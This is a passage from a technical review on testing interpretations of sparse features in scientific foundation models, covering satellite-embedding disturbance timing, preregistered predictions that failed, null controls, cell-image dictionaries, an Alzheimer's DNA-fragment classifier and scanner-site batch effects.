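| Friederike | January 2018 | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 | 23 of 23 |
| Vaia | October 2018 | 2018 | 2018 | 2019 | 41 of 60 |

Features that always peaked in the year of the storm would have put Xavier's damage in 2017. An oddity in the 2018 images would have put Vaia's damage in 2018. The growing season gives the right year for all three storms. (Young and Keshav date Xavier to 10 November, although it struck Germany on 5 October, but the prediction is the same either way.)

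Of the 89 Vaia tiles, 19 peaked before 2018 or after 2019. The other 70 all peaked in 2019, because the table's counts for that year (6, 23 and 41) add up to the total for the two-year window. A peak after 2019 could plausibly come from clearing fallen trees or losing more trees, since either would change the surface again. Eurac Research reports that in South Tyrol, one of the areas Vaia hit, the amount of windthrown timber rose in both 2019 and 2020, and a bark beetle outbreak began in 2020. A peak before the storm would be evidence against the features.

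Neighbouring tiles hit by the same storm are not independent, so the result is closer to three observations than to 89. The timing of the images is also a simpler explanation for the three peak years than the growing season. An annual embedding summarises a calendar year, so after a storm in October, less than three months of that year's images show the damaged forest, while all of the following year's images do.

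Fires in the southeastern United States suggest that regrowth also matters. Land managers there set prescribed fires to burn off undergrowth, which grows back within weeks. For about 80 per cent of these fires, the feature peaked in the year of the burn, and the month of ignition made little difference.

In the western United States, the signal peaked in the year of the fire for only 2 per cent of wildfires, which Young and Keshav attribute to the slow recovery of mountain conifers. However, part of this result comes from their selection of western features that showed a strong contrast in the year after the fire. Knezevic, Atzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Annual Earth-observation embeddings encode wildfire disturbance and support simplified burned area mapping*, found that whole Tessera embeddings separated burned from unburned pixels most clearly in the fire year. They took equal numbers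 of burned and unburned pixels, mostly for fires in the western United States, and sorted them into two clusters without using the labels. The clusters agreed with the burn maps on 65 per cent of pixels the year before the fire, 90 per cent in the fire year and 72 per cent the year after.

The two results are compatible, since the embedding as a whole may change most in the fire year while the 32 features capture an effect that is strongest a year later. If so, the western result applies only to the features the screen selected and doesn't show when a fire appears in the Tessera embedding as a whole. Screening on the fire year might have selected a different family of features.

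### Severity, cause and early warning

Young and Keshav ranked 336 southeastern fires by how strongly they activated a family of features selected using wildfires. The fires were similar in size and region, and 57 per cent were wildfires while the rest were prescribed. In each of the top four deciles by activation, 88 to 94 per cent were wildfires. They conclude that the features record severity, because prescribed fires are usually milder. This evidence is indirect because it compares kinds of fire. A more direct test would compare activation with mapped severity among wildfires alone.

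The features could not distinguish between causes that leave similar surfaces. Storms, bark beetles and timber harvests all remove the tree canopy, and the families for these disturbances share most of their features. The team also tested the features unique to the wind and beetle family or to the harvest family, but these did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of damage apart in 309 matched pairs.

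Fire leaves a distinctive surface. The 32 features from the Dixie Fire outscored 95 per cent of random feature sets on 38 per cent of European fire units, but on only 3 per cent of harvest units and none of the 89 windstorm tiles. These features therefore respond to more than the loss of trees, although they missed many European fires.

To look for early warning signs, Young and Keshav reversed the screen and searched for features that rose before bark beetle or wind damage. On held-out units, the average rise was 0.014, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.001 to 0.136. They found no warning signal, but the interval is too wide to rule one out. Combining the two damage types may also have hidden a signal, because trees attacked by beetles could show stress beforehand, but there is little reason to expect it before wind damage.

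The embedding also contains more precise timing information than the peak year. Knezevic and colleagues trained a model to estimate a fire's starting date from the Tessera embeddings of its burned pixels. The model's average error was 22 days, or 13 days for fires whose burned area another model had mapped well. A probe could therefore recover the approximate date within the year, although the features had been used only to find the year.

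### Removing the fire features

Young and Keshav also tested how much a fire probe depends on the Dixie family. They fitted the probe to the original embeddings, subtracted the contribution of the family's 32 features, and ran the same probe again. Its accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, while removing 32 random features made no measurable difference. Removing the family did not affect probes for slope direction or for telling trees from grass.

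The probe clearly relied on the directions the team removed. The result is weaker evidence that the embedding stores most of its information about fire in those directions, because the team did not fit a new probe after the removal, and a new probe might find other traces of the fire. The random sets also matched the family only in number, whereas Neeraj and Sarkar had matched both number and contribution to the reconstruction.

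### Tessera and AlphaEarth

The two products differ in which changes they record. For 21 small southeastern wildfires, the screen found 15 features in Tessera and none in AlphaEarth. In Tessera's original embeddings, the typical distance between burned and unburned land after such a fire was 1.56 times its largest value in earlier years. In AlphaEarth it was 1.09 times, so the fires barely stood out. AlphaEarth separated corn from soy better, by 3.19 standard deviations compared with 1.43 in Tessera.

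AlphaEarth also retained a larger share of a fire's signal two years after the peak. The signal peaked in the first year after burning for 216 of 240 large western fires in Tessera, compared with 84 in AlphaEarth. Knezevic and colleagues found a similar weakness for mild fires. Their mapping model missed 29 per cent of low-severity burned pixels with AlphaEarth and 11 per cent with Tessera, but under 1 per cent of high-severity pixels with either.

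Young and Keshav suspect that training explains the difference. Tessera learned to produce the same embedding from different random selections of a single year's images, so the embedding has to describe that year. They say that AlphaEarth draws on images from neighbouring times, which would smooth over brief events, but Benson and colleagues describe AlphaEarth's encoder as summarising the images from one year. The two products also differ in their training targets and in whether they use surrounding pixels, so comparing only these two cannot identify the cause. AlphaEarth also does not always show fires late, since the family that correctly dated 94 per cent of the Canadian fires came from it.

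### Applying the test to an unnamed feature

The main result is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the features had to stay low before an event and rise afterwards, and they did so on thousands of events that were not used to select them. The study shows that the method can connect features to real changes on the ground. But Young and Keshav chose the features using maps of fires, harvests and crops, so in the terms of Beattie and colleagues the result is confirmation rather than discovery.

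Researchers would have no map of events to start from for an unnamed feature. They could look for places where the feature suddenly became active, but they could not use the dates of those changes to show that the timing was right. They would need event dates from an independent source.

*Forecasting Earth Surface Change in Embedding Space* (Li, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible source of candidate events. Its model predicts a place's next embedding from its past and flags places where the observed embedding is unexpectedly different. It needs no labels for the kinds of change it detects. In tests on 55 events of six known types, including dam breaks, fires and oil leaks, on average it found 65 per cent of the affected pixels, and 49 per cent of the pixels it flagged were correct. Someone would therefore still have to check the candidates against other records.

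The comparison areas would also need to be chosen more carefully. A tile's burned land may have been forest while its unburned land includes farmland, and a drought in the year of the fire could affect the two differently. Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Static Land-Cover and Fire-Related Information in Low-Dimensional Tessera Embeddings*, paired each of 4,351 burned sites with an unburned one no more than 50 kilometres away that had the same land cover the year before. The size of the embedding change still ranked burned sites above unburned ones with an AUROC of 0.80. Their exploratory tests on floods and growing settlements gave mixed results, so fire may be an unusually easy case.

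With a list of dated changes and matched comparison sites, researchers could use half the events to work out what the feature responds to and how long after a change it appears. For fire, the expected time window came from ecology in advance, but for an unnamed change they would have to learn it from these events. They would then fix the proposed meaning and the window, and ask people who had not seen the activations to determine what happened at the remaining sites. To estimate what the search would find by chance, they would repeat all of it with false dates.

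The test would still miss some candidate features. A feature for a type of savanna that stays the same for decades has no dated event to test it against. A feature for a lasting change, such as a new road, would fail the current screen because the change does not fade. Dropping the third condition would let that feature through, but might also admit features that follow a slow drift in the satellite or its processing.

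## Predictions and falsifiers registered in advance

In pre-registration, researchers write down and date their predictions, thresholds and analysis before anyone sees the data that will test them. The dated record gives readers evidence that these choices came first, which Young and Keshav's fixed time windows lacked.

A researcher who keeps test data out of the search for a feature can still choose how to analyze those data. To test whether a feature marks dust lanes in galaxies, for example, the researcher might choose among three ways to measure redness, two rules for dropping poor images and two thresholds for high activation. If a paper gave only the best of these 12 analyses, readers would not know that the result came from a second search. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* points out that this can happen without any wish to mislead.

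In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested in 2,430 ways whether language models show anchoring, in which estimates shift towards a number given earlier. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have reported either one, depending on which test they chose.

In a useful registration, researchers specify the quantity to measure, the direction of the effect, the smallest effect that counts and the objects to exclude. They also state a falsifier, the result that would make them give up the claim. Vaccaro's template also includes a question about how many versions the researchers tried beforehand.

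A registered prediction is a weaker test if it doesn't state the smallest effect that would count as success. In *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026), a study of gene-perturbation prediction, one registered criterion required only a clearly positive gain on two datasets. The gain on one dataset was smaller than the value quoted in the plan, but this did not count as a failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a numerical threshold prevents researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one.

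### Evidence of the date

Many studies that call their predictions registered have no independent record of when they were written. Some publish a hash, a short string computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the time its plan was frozen as 09:16:03 on 26 October 2026, but states that only a private repository records that time. A reader can use the hash to confirm that a copy of the plan is unchanged, but not that the plan existed on that date. *Predicting silent failures of learned inference under restricted access* (2026) also uses a hash of its predictions without an outside registry, and so calls the study "pre-specified".

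A public registry such as OSF Registries solves this problem by dating the plan. Posting a hash of the plan somewhere public that the researchers do not control would also work, and would keep the plan secret until the results are available.

An independent date on a registration proves little if the data already exist, because someone could look at the colours in a published galaxy catalogue and then register a prediction about them. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* still recommends registering in such cases, because registration separates tests of a prediction from exploration. It is safest to register before the survey releases the galaxy data, or before anyone measures the quantity being predicted.

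### Registered predictions that failed

Most of the detailed records of failed predictions come from research on language models. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) studied how small models learn a rule and then lose it. Li and Sreedhar expected a rule to survive if the training text supported it often enough. For example, a model should prefer "she" to "he" after "Sue cried because". One model followed this rule in 94 per cent of test sentences by step 925 of training and in almost none by step 3,500, although the training text still contained evidence for it.

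They committed 42 predictions to version control, each before reading the data that would test it. Of these, 22 passed and 12 failed. The other 8 received no verdict because a measure or an edit to the training text had failed a validity check. At least one of those 8 would have passed without the checks, since the edit had the predicted effect but also damaged unrelated abilities. Seven of the ten groups of predictions had a falsifier, and the results met two of these falsifiers.

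One of the two failed predictions concerned how strongly a model favours "she" over "he". It assumed that every model trained on web text would lose the rule, but one still applied it in 77 per cent of cases. The other was that adding supporting sentences to the training text would restore a lost rule. No amount did, even at three times the density at which the rule survives in a collection of simple stories. That removing support destroys a rule but adding it back does not restore it became a main finding of the paper. Because the sentences might have come too late in training, Li and Sreedhar registered a dated amendment and trained new models that received them early, but the rule still did not return.

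Their record also shows that a falsifier can be too hard to trigger. A theory of how much support a rule needs made two predictions about rankings, and both failed. But the registered falsifier required the best-supported rules to be lost while the worst-supported ones survived. That did not happen, so the theory was not formally falsified. The registered counting program had also missed every girl's name in the web text, which a trial run could have revealed.

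Li and Sreedhar have registered predictions that they will test on models trained from three more seeds. They have trained these models but have not looked at the results. This protects against conclusions fitted to the first three seeds. It cannot show whether the conclusions hold for other training text, because all the models were trained on the same text.

### A size effect in the registered measure

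A prediction can also fail because the measure is faulty. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, asked when a sparse autoencoder merges related concepts, so that apple, banana and pear share a single "fruit" direction. In their idealised model, each kind of fruit is the shared direction plus a direction of its own with length $\alpha$, and every active feature adds a cost $\lambda$ to the loss. If $k$ kinds are present, separate features cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. The shared direction alone costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. Merging is therefore at least as cheap when

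$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

The team predicted that families of concepts with a higher threshold would merge less, and registered a test of this on 50 word families in the language model Pythia-160m. A correlation of −0.6 or lower between threshold and merging would pass, and one above −0.3 would falsify the prediction. The measured correlation was +0.41, which falsified it.

The team blames family size. They had measured merging as the largest share of a family's words with the same most active feature. In a family of $K$ words, this share is at least $1/K$, which is 0.25 for four words and 0.10 for ten. They had also used $K$ in place of $k$ in the threshold, where the factor $K/(K-1)$ falls from 1.33 to 1.11 over the same range. Both quantities tend to fall as families grow, which pushes the correlation upwards whether or not the theory is right. Running the measure on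 randomly grouped words before registering would probably have revealed this.

Controlling for size lowered the correlation to 0.14, still far from −0.6. Zhang and colleagues concede that their diagnosis only partly separates a bad measure from a wrong theory. They also describe a replication on a larger model inconsistently. The correlation there was +0.49, and they say both that controlling for size brought it close to zero and that doing so changed it by at most 0.05.

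They then developed a different measure on one set of families, froze it and applied it to families they had not used to develop it. The correlations were −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers of the model, stronger than in any of 500 random groupings. This is a fair test of a new hypothesis, but the abstract reports this success and omits the registered failure, which appears only later in the paper.

### A hole score that could not see holes

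Aguilar Martín (2026), in *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, tested a popular belief that gaps in an embedding map of existing work show where new work will appear. He mapped computer games, computer-science papers and patents, and divided each map into 256 cells. The registered "hole" score compared each cell's share of random points with its share of real items. The score did not usefully predict which cells would grow fastest, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.54.

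This no longer looked like evidence against the belief once Aguilar Martín tested the score. He made artificial holes by deleting all the items in part of a map, and the score failed to detect them (AUROC 0.45 to 0.59). In a space of 1,024 dimensions, random points lie far from every real item, so which cell they fall in depends largely on the cells' sizes and positions. These two properties explained 59 to 72 per cent of the variation in the score's ranking of cells.

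Three other scores detected the artificial holes, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.99. They also predicted growth poorly, at 0.30 to 0.66, whereas the share of recent items in a cell achieved 0.73 to 0.92. The negative conclusion therefore mostly held, but it rests on the later scores. Aguilar Martín registered the validity check only after seeing the main results, and the dates of all his plans are recorded only in his own repository.

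Two of his other tests had problems that he could have found in advance. He predicted that no new item would be extremely far from all past ones, and none of the 122,331 new items was. But text from entirely different fields wasn't either, so the prediction could hardly have failed. The other test required 200 matched controls for each target, and no target had that many.

### A theory revised twice

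A researcher's forum post describes two failed predictions about what small sequence models encode. The researcher hypothesized that a model represents a fact about the world only if it needs that fact to predict the next token. Predicting the next step through a maze requires the current position and the goal, but not the starting cell. The researcher therefore predicted that a probe's accuracy at recovering the starting cell would be at most 0.10 higher for a trained model than for an untrained one, but the difference was 0.15.

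The researcher then revised the theory to propose that models also carry their inputs forward whether or not they need them, and tested this on web-server logs. As predicted, the researcher could recover the size of a session's first request, but could also recover a running count of large responses, which the model supposedly did not need to compute. The count scored 0.22 higher on the trained model than on the untrained one, even after controlling for position in the session.

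The recorded threshold made it harder to call 0.15 a trace and keep the original theory. Because the prediction failed, the researcher had to revise the theory. The revision was specific enough to test, and half of it failed too. The plan did not include the control for position, however, and the researcher had no direct check that the maze model had learned to make valid moves.

### Empty models and consequence tests

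*Natural Ungrokking* and the embedding-map study both needed a check that a test can recognise a real case. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* combines such a check with two others and expresses the results as three rates:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberately empty or false candidates that a test accepts.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of genuine candidates that it accepts.
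- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, other than the deliberate nulls, that also pass a separate test of something the claim implies.

The paper's simplest empty candidate is a reduced model that replaces every state of a physical system with zero. Physicists want a reduced model to have closure, which means that its future can be predicted without the details it leaves out. The zero model meets this requirement perfectly because zero stays zero. It passed the closure test on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems. The other five tests failed numerically because the system's equations were undefined at the point that zero stood for.

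A second test measures whether a reduced model preserves quantities the researchers chose beforehand. The score is 1 if the model reproduces them exactly, and zero or below if it does no better than predicting their average. The empty model failed this test on all 129 systems.

On artificial systems with known answers, the closure test alone accepted 47 of 72 empty models, a null acceptance rate of 0.65. The two tests together accepted none of the 72 empty models and all 24 genuine ones. When a program estimated the genuine models itself, 17 of the 24 passed. The program found no acceptable model for any of the 129 chaotic systems, so the evidence that the tests recognise real reductions comes only from artificial cases.

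A proposed meaning for a sparse feature can be too broad to be informative. For example, "galaxies with some visible structure" would fit the top images of almost any feature. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* warns against a related habit it calls vacuous repair, which means weakening a failed claim until it is trivially true. Registering the original claim lets readers compare it with the final one and see whether it was weakened.

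For sparse features in language models, the team labelled each feature by enrichment, meaning how much more common a token is where the feature is active. The consequence test was whether removing the feature harmed predictions of that token more than predictions of other tokens. The test supported 45% of the labels, against 0.5% for controls.

The figure of 0.45 covers only the 405 features, out of 600 selected, that the team could evaluate. Of the rest, 191 had labels that were too rare in the test text, and 118 of those had the same label, the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article. Counting all the untestable features as unsupported lowers the figure to 0.31.

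The team checked how often the removal test missed real effects by trying it on directions constructed to affect the labelled token. In the two model layers where this check worked, the test detected 90 per cent of the constructed directions but supported only 40 per cent of the feature labels. Missed effects therefore explain little of the shortfall in those layers, unless real features have weaker effects than the constructed directions. Activating features where they were normally inactive supported 65 per cent of labels, but this second intervention was not part of the plan and had no matched controls.

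The team wrote the plan for the removal test on 1 September 2026, before the first run with matched controls. They defined the main result as the difference between the rates for the features and the controls, and committed to withdrawing the claim if the confidence interval included zero. In the first run, the rate was 0.46 for the features and 0.07 for the controls.

The published rates of 0.45 and 0.005 come from a later analysis. After seeing the first result, the team changed how it split the data, defined a label, removed a feature and chose the controls, among other things. The difference between the rates rose only from 0.39 to 0.45, so the main claim does not depend on these changes. But the ratio rose from about 7 to 90, so the very low rate of support among controls does depend on them. For the closure experiment, the paper states only that the team fixed both thresholds before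 evaluation.

### The missing test of an unnamed concept

No published study appears to have registered a test of an unnamed concept in a scientific foundation model, although a plan could exist in a registry without a paper. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports many candidates for such a test. In the cell models Geneformer and scGPT, 41 to 55 per cent of sparse features match no entry in the standard biological databases. Nearly all of these are active together with features that do match, but this is almost unavoidable because the features fall into only 6 to 12 broad groups. The study did not test the unmatched features by experiment.

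The closest preregistered test evaluated whole embeddings. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (Shoeibi and Yousefi, 2026) tested whether embeddings from three cell models help predict how strongly cells respond when researchers suppress a gene. It compared each embedding with ordinary measurements of gene activity, random numbers and shuffled embeddings. A strong result required a gain of at least 0.02 in $R^2$ over the ordinary measurements, both on average and in at least four of five training seeds.

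All three models easily beat the random and shuffled controls, but none met the standard for a strong result. On one dataset, Geneformer explained 79.4 per cent of the variance, compared with 76.5 per cent for ordinary measurements. The average gain of 2.9 percentage points was large enough, but too few seeds showed a gain of at least 2 points. Without the rule about seeds, the paper could have reported an improvement.

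Shoeibi and Yousefi class all three results as "partial external replication". The registered definition of this category is generous, since a model can qualify just by beating random numbers. scGPT and UCE qualified even though they did worse than ordinary measurements. The original registration covered only Geneformer, and the team later applied the same rules to the other two models.

### An invented registration for dust lanes

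The following plan shows what a registration could contain for a Euclid feature that Wu and Walmsley found, which seems to mark dust lanes. **The plan and all its numbers are invented.** It uses attenuation, the dimming of light by dust, measured in magnitudes. An attenuation of 0.20 magnitudes means that dust removes about 17 per cent of the light. Astronomers can estimate attenuation from two hydrogen lines, one red and one blue. Without dust, the ratio of the red line's strength to the blue line's is nearly fixed. Dust raises this ratio by absorbing more of the blue light.

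| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Number 212 in a frozen dictionary. "Active" means the top 5 per cent of activations, and "inactive" means zero |
| Sample | Edge-on disc galaxies whose spectra nobody has yet taken |
| Matching | Pairs of one active and one inactive galaxy, with inclination within 2 degrees, stellar mass within 25 per cent and redshift within 0.01; at least 400 pairs |
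| Exclusions | Images with a bright star or a telescope ghost |
| Faint blue lines | Use the lowest attenuation the spectrum allows |
| Prediction | Active galaxies have more attenuation, by at least 0.20 magnitudes on average, with the whole 95 per cent interval above 0.20 |
| Instrument checks | Adding an artificial lane to an image raises the activation in at least 80 per cent of 200 trials, and repeat spectra agree to within 0.10 magnitudes on average. If either check fails, there is no verdict |
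| Falsifier 1 | The whole 95 per cent interval lies below 0.20 magnitudes |
| Falsifier 2 | Specialists who cannot see the activations choose the active galaxy as having the clearer lane in fewer than 60 per cent of pairs |

The rule for faint lines matters because heavy dust can make the blue line too weak to measure. Dropping galaxies with unmeasurable blue lines after seeing the spectra would remove some of the dustiest cases.

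Suppose the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.6 magnitudes. With 400 pairs, the average has a standard error of 0.03 and a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.06. If the true difference were 0.30, the prediction would pass about 91 per cent of the time with 400 pairs, but only about 22 per cent with 50. The team should therefore count the available pairs before anyone takes the spectra, which it can do without attenuation data.

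The plan needs a minimum effect because, with 400 pairs, a true difference of only 0.10 would usually give an estimate significantly above zero. A plan that predicted only the direction would count that as a success. Under this plan, the same difference would meet the first falsifier about 91 per cent of the time. A feature that mainly tracks something else and only slightly tracks dust, like the impure features in Mencattini and colleagues' ant experiment, would therefore usually fail. If the interval included 0.20, the result would be undecided.

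The two falsifiers guard against different alternative explanations. If a feature tracked dust spread evenly through a disc, it could pass the attenuation test, but specialists would not see clearer lanes. A feature that tracked image sharpness could pass the visual test, because lanes are easier to see in sharp images, but sharpness would not change the hydrogen lines. If the team registered several features at once, it would also have to correct for the number of tests.

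Dust lanes already have a name, so this plan would test a known concept that the Euclid tree leaves out. For a feature nobody can name, researchers could still freeze the feature and predict a measured quantity. They could not paint the unknown pattern onto an image, so they could replace the second falsifier by showing people example images of active and inactive galaxies and asking them to sort new ones.

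### Exploration before registration

Some researchers worry that registration discourages exploration. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 7 per cent of participants named this as a drawback, and 13 per cent as a possible harm of making registration compulsory. This concern seems especially relevant to sparse autoencoders because they are mainly used for exploration.

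The usual reply is to explore freely, then freeze one feature and register what it should predict in new data. The data must be new because, as *Preregistration of exploratory research* argues, the same data cannot both generate a hypothesis and test it. Vaccaro adds that a surprising result is more credible if researchers label it exploratory and then confirm it in a registered study.

This only works if the second stage is new, because someone could otherwise run the test privately and register it after it had succeeded. Waldron and Allen (2022), in *Not all pre-registrations are equal*, warn that some publishing formats allow flexible analysis to be presented as confirmatory. Vaccaro's requirement to disclose earlier trials makes cheating riskier but depends on honesty. Measurements made after the plan is registered offer better protection.

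Two stages also need more data, which is a problem for rare patterns. If a feature is active on only 60 galaxies and researchers use half of them to interpret it, at most 30 pairs remain for the test. With the invented scatter above, the 95 per cent interval would extend 0.21 magnitudes either side of the average, too wide to usefully test for a difference of 0.20. Researchers would have to publish the pattern as exploratory and wait for more galaxies. If those 60 came from the 380,000 well-resolved galaxies in Euclid's first release, the same rate would give about 16,000 among the 100 million the survey should eventually resolve, though only some of those will have spectra.

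## Cell images and a disease classifier: tests by experiment

Astronomers can measure a galaxy's dust but cannot remove it to see whether a feature responds. Biologists can run this kind of experiment by switching off a gene in one dish of cells and leaving it working in another. Because they choose which cells to alter, a consistent difference between the dishes must come from the switched-off gene or from a difference in handling.

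In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2024) looked for features in a model trained on microscope images of such cells. The cells grow in small wells, and dyes mark parts such as the nucleus and the mitochondria. The larger of the two models they studied is a masked autoencoder with 1.9 billion parameters that represents each image crop as 1,664 numbers.

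### Whitening with control cells

A dictionary trained to reconstruct embeddings favours whatever varies most. In cells this is often the stage of cell division, which varies in every well whether or not anyone has altered a gene. Donhauser and colleagues therefore rescaled the embeddings using control cells, whose genes nobody had altered:

$$\tilde{x}=W(x-\mu),\qquad W\,\Sigma\,W^{\top}=I .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average embedding of the control cells and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. After this step, called whitening, the control cells vary equally in every direction.

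Suppose control cells have a standard deviation of 10 along a direction that follows cell division and 0.5 along one that follows cell shape. Knocking out a gene moves cells by 2 along the shape direction. A dictionary that omits cell division adds 100 to the average squared error, while one that omits the knockout's effect adds 4 on the altered cells. After whitening, these figures are 1 and 16, so learning the knockout's effect now does more to reduce the training error.

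Whitening needs no list of nuisance variables, unlike the matching used for neutrino events. But it suppresses a nuisance only if that nuisance varies among the control cells, and it can also hide real effects. For example, a knockout that slows cell division would move cells along the direction that whitening shrinks most.

### Choosing features in rounds

The team also replaced the usual top-*k* encoder with iterative codebook feature learning (ICFL). A top-*k* encoder picks all its active features at once, so it may pick several that describe the same dominant pattern. ICFL picks the five directions that best match the embedding, subtracts their best combined fit, and repeats this on the remainder. After 20 rounds, at most 100 of the 8,192 features are active. ICFL has no encoder weights to train, and training keeps updating any direction that matches some embedding.

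With whitening, 341 of the ICFL features were almost never active, compared with 8,026 in the top-*k* dictionary, which left the latter with only 166 working features and makes it a weak baseline. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* reports that only 0.5 per cent of top-*k* features were inactive in the gene-activity model Geneformer, so the problem is not inherent in the design.

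ICFL features matched individual labels more closely than top-*k* features did. But when both methods used whitening, probes fitted to their reconstructions were about equally accurate, and leaving out whitening clearly lowered their accuracy. Whitening therefore seems to matter more than the choice of encoder for keeping biological information.

### Matching features to altered genes

Donhauser and colleagues calculated each feature's selectivity for each label. Selectivity is the share of images with the label that activate the feature, minus the share of other images that do. For an on-off feature, a selectivity of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.6. The table also gives the accuracy of a probe on the original embeddings, averaged over the labels.

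| Labels | Number of labels | Probe accuracy | Features with selectivity above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 97.2% | 455 |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 87.8% | 77 |
| Gene silenced with siRNA | 1,138 | 51.6% | 141 |
| Gene knocked out with CRISPR | 5 | 94.6% | 2 |
| Functional group of the knocked-out gene | 39 | 32.1% | 37 |

(CRISPR cuts the gene itself, while siRNA destroys the messages made from it and often affects other genes too.)

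A batch is only a set of wells that researchers processed together, and the 77 features in the batch row show that whitening did not remove differences between batches. For every other row, the team trained and tested the probes on separate experiments, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a batch. The selectivity scores use all the images, so batch differences could still affect them.

The team also doesn't report how much selectivity to expect by chance. With about 71 images per silenced gene, a feature active at random on half of all images would reach a selectivity of about 0.19 for the best of the 1,138 genes. Most features are active far less often, so chance is unlikely to explain many of the 141 matches, but it could explain a few.

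The more demanding comparison was with CellProfiler, a program that calculates 964 measurements designed by specialists. For silenced genes, the best sparse feature was nearly as selective as the best CellProfiler measurement, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.71 across genes. The dictionary therefore captured much of what specialists could already measure, without anyone designing the measurements. However, the comparison favoured the dictionary, because it offered 8,192 candidate features and the team limited CellProfiler to about 100 active measurements per image, although CellProfiler did best with about 300.

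### Cells that escaped a knockout

Donhauser and colleagues do not report a feature for a previously unknown biological phenomenon. The closest case is a feature that distinguishes between cells that have the same label. A label records which gene the researchers targeted in a well, but CRISPR does not alter every cell, and the labels do not show which cells it left unaltered.

The feature is associated with knockouts of genes for adherens junctions, which hold neighbouring cells together. Cells without these junctions become small, round and isolated. A specialist examined 124 cells in five images by eye and judged that 93 were affected and 31 looked normal. A map showing how closely each part of the images matched the feature was bright over all 93 affected cells and dark over 27 of the 31 normal-looking ones.

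This agreement does not show that the 27 cells still had a working gene, because the specialist and the model both relied on the same picture. Staining each cell for the missing protein would show whether the gene still worked. The feature also matched the empty background about as well as it matched the affected cells, so it may track gaps between cells. Researchers could check this by growing unaltered cells at low density, where the feature should rise if it tracks gaps but stay low if it tracks missing junctions.

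### From an Alzheimer's classifier to DNA fragments

Prima Mente, a biology company, built the foundation model Pleiades to read DNA together with methylation, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* describes the model's training on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. The company then trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from the DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood.

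Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined this classifier in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. (Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.) They went from the model to a measurable quantity in five steps:

1. Probes on the last layer of Pleiades recovered the length and methylation of each fragment well, and its position in the genome less well.
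2. A sparse autoencoder split the same layer into features. The team used gradients, which estimate how a small change in each feature would alter the prediction, and traced most of the classifier's performance to nine features.
3. All nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
4. The team calculated seven summaries of fragment length, such as the median and the share of short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 quantities.
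5. They resampled the training patients 100 times, kept the 11 quantities selected in at least 90 of the samples, and fitted a logistic regression.

The final model doesn't use embeddings, so anyone with the sequencing data can calculate it. Fragment length was already familiar in cancer research, but earlier work on Alzheimer's had concentrated on methylation. The candidate discovery is therefore a new relation between fragment length and Alzheimer's.

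The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of them with Alzheimer's and the rest controls of similar age and sex. The team tested the model on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA, which differed in age, method of diagnosis and laboratory processing.

| Quantities in the model | AUROC in the 25 new people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
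| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length predicted better than chance in people who were not in the model's training data. This is much stronger evidence than the resampling, which always drew on the same 81 people and would have preserved any accidental difference between the groups. But 25 people are too few to show that fragment length predicts better than methylation. If the two errors were independent, the gap of 0.23 would have a standard error of about 0.16. Both models scored the same people, though, so a proper comparison would have to use the paired scores.

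The evidence from the shape of the embeddings is harder to assess. When the team plotted the fragments in three dimensions, length followed a U-shaped curve. They concluded that the model represents 167 base pairs differently from other lengths. This is the typical length of DNA wrapped around one protein spool plus its connecting stretch. However, the report describes the curvature at that length as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

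Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. For example, white blood cells break down when blood stands too long before processing, and they release long pieces of DNA. If patients' samples waited longer than controls', fragment length would separate the groups in any cohort collected the same way. The model did not detect Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51), which is evidence that it was not detecting a general sign of brain disease. But a model that relied on handling differences would also fail if the Parkinson's study handled patients' and controls' blood alike, so the result does not rule out a handling effect.

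### When a disease feature is a hospital feature

Batch effects can be a serious problem in embeddings of brain scans. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied BrainLM and SwiFT, two foundation models of functional MRI, which records changes in blood oxygen across the brain. One of the datasets, ADHD-200, contains scans of 760 young people from nine sites, counting three separate groups scanned at Peking University as three sites. A linear classifier using BrainLM embeddings identified the site with 94 per cent accuracy and an ADHD diagnosis with 67 per cent.

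BrainLM's accuracy at diagnosis is no evidence that its embeddings contain anything about ADHD beyond what can be inferred from the site. Of the 760 participants, 488 are controls, so labelling everyone healthy would be right 64 per cent of the time. Always choosing the more common label at each participant's site would be right 67 per cent of the time. SwiFT reached 71 per cent, but the test set appears to have about 230 people, so the standard error is about 3 points.

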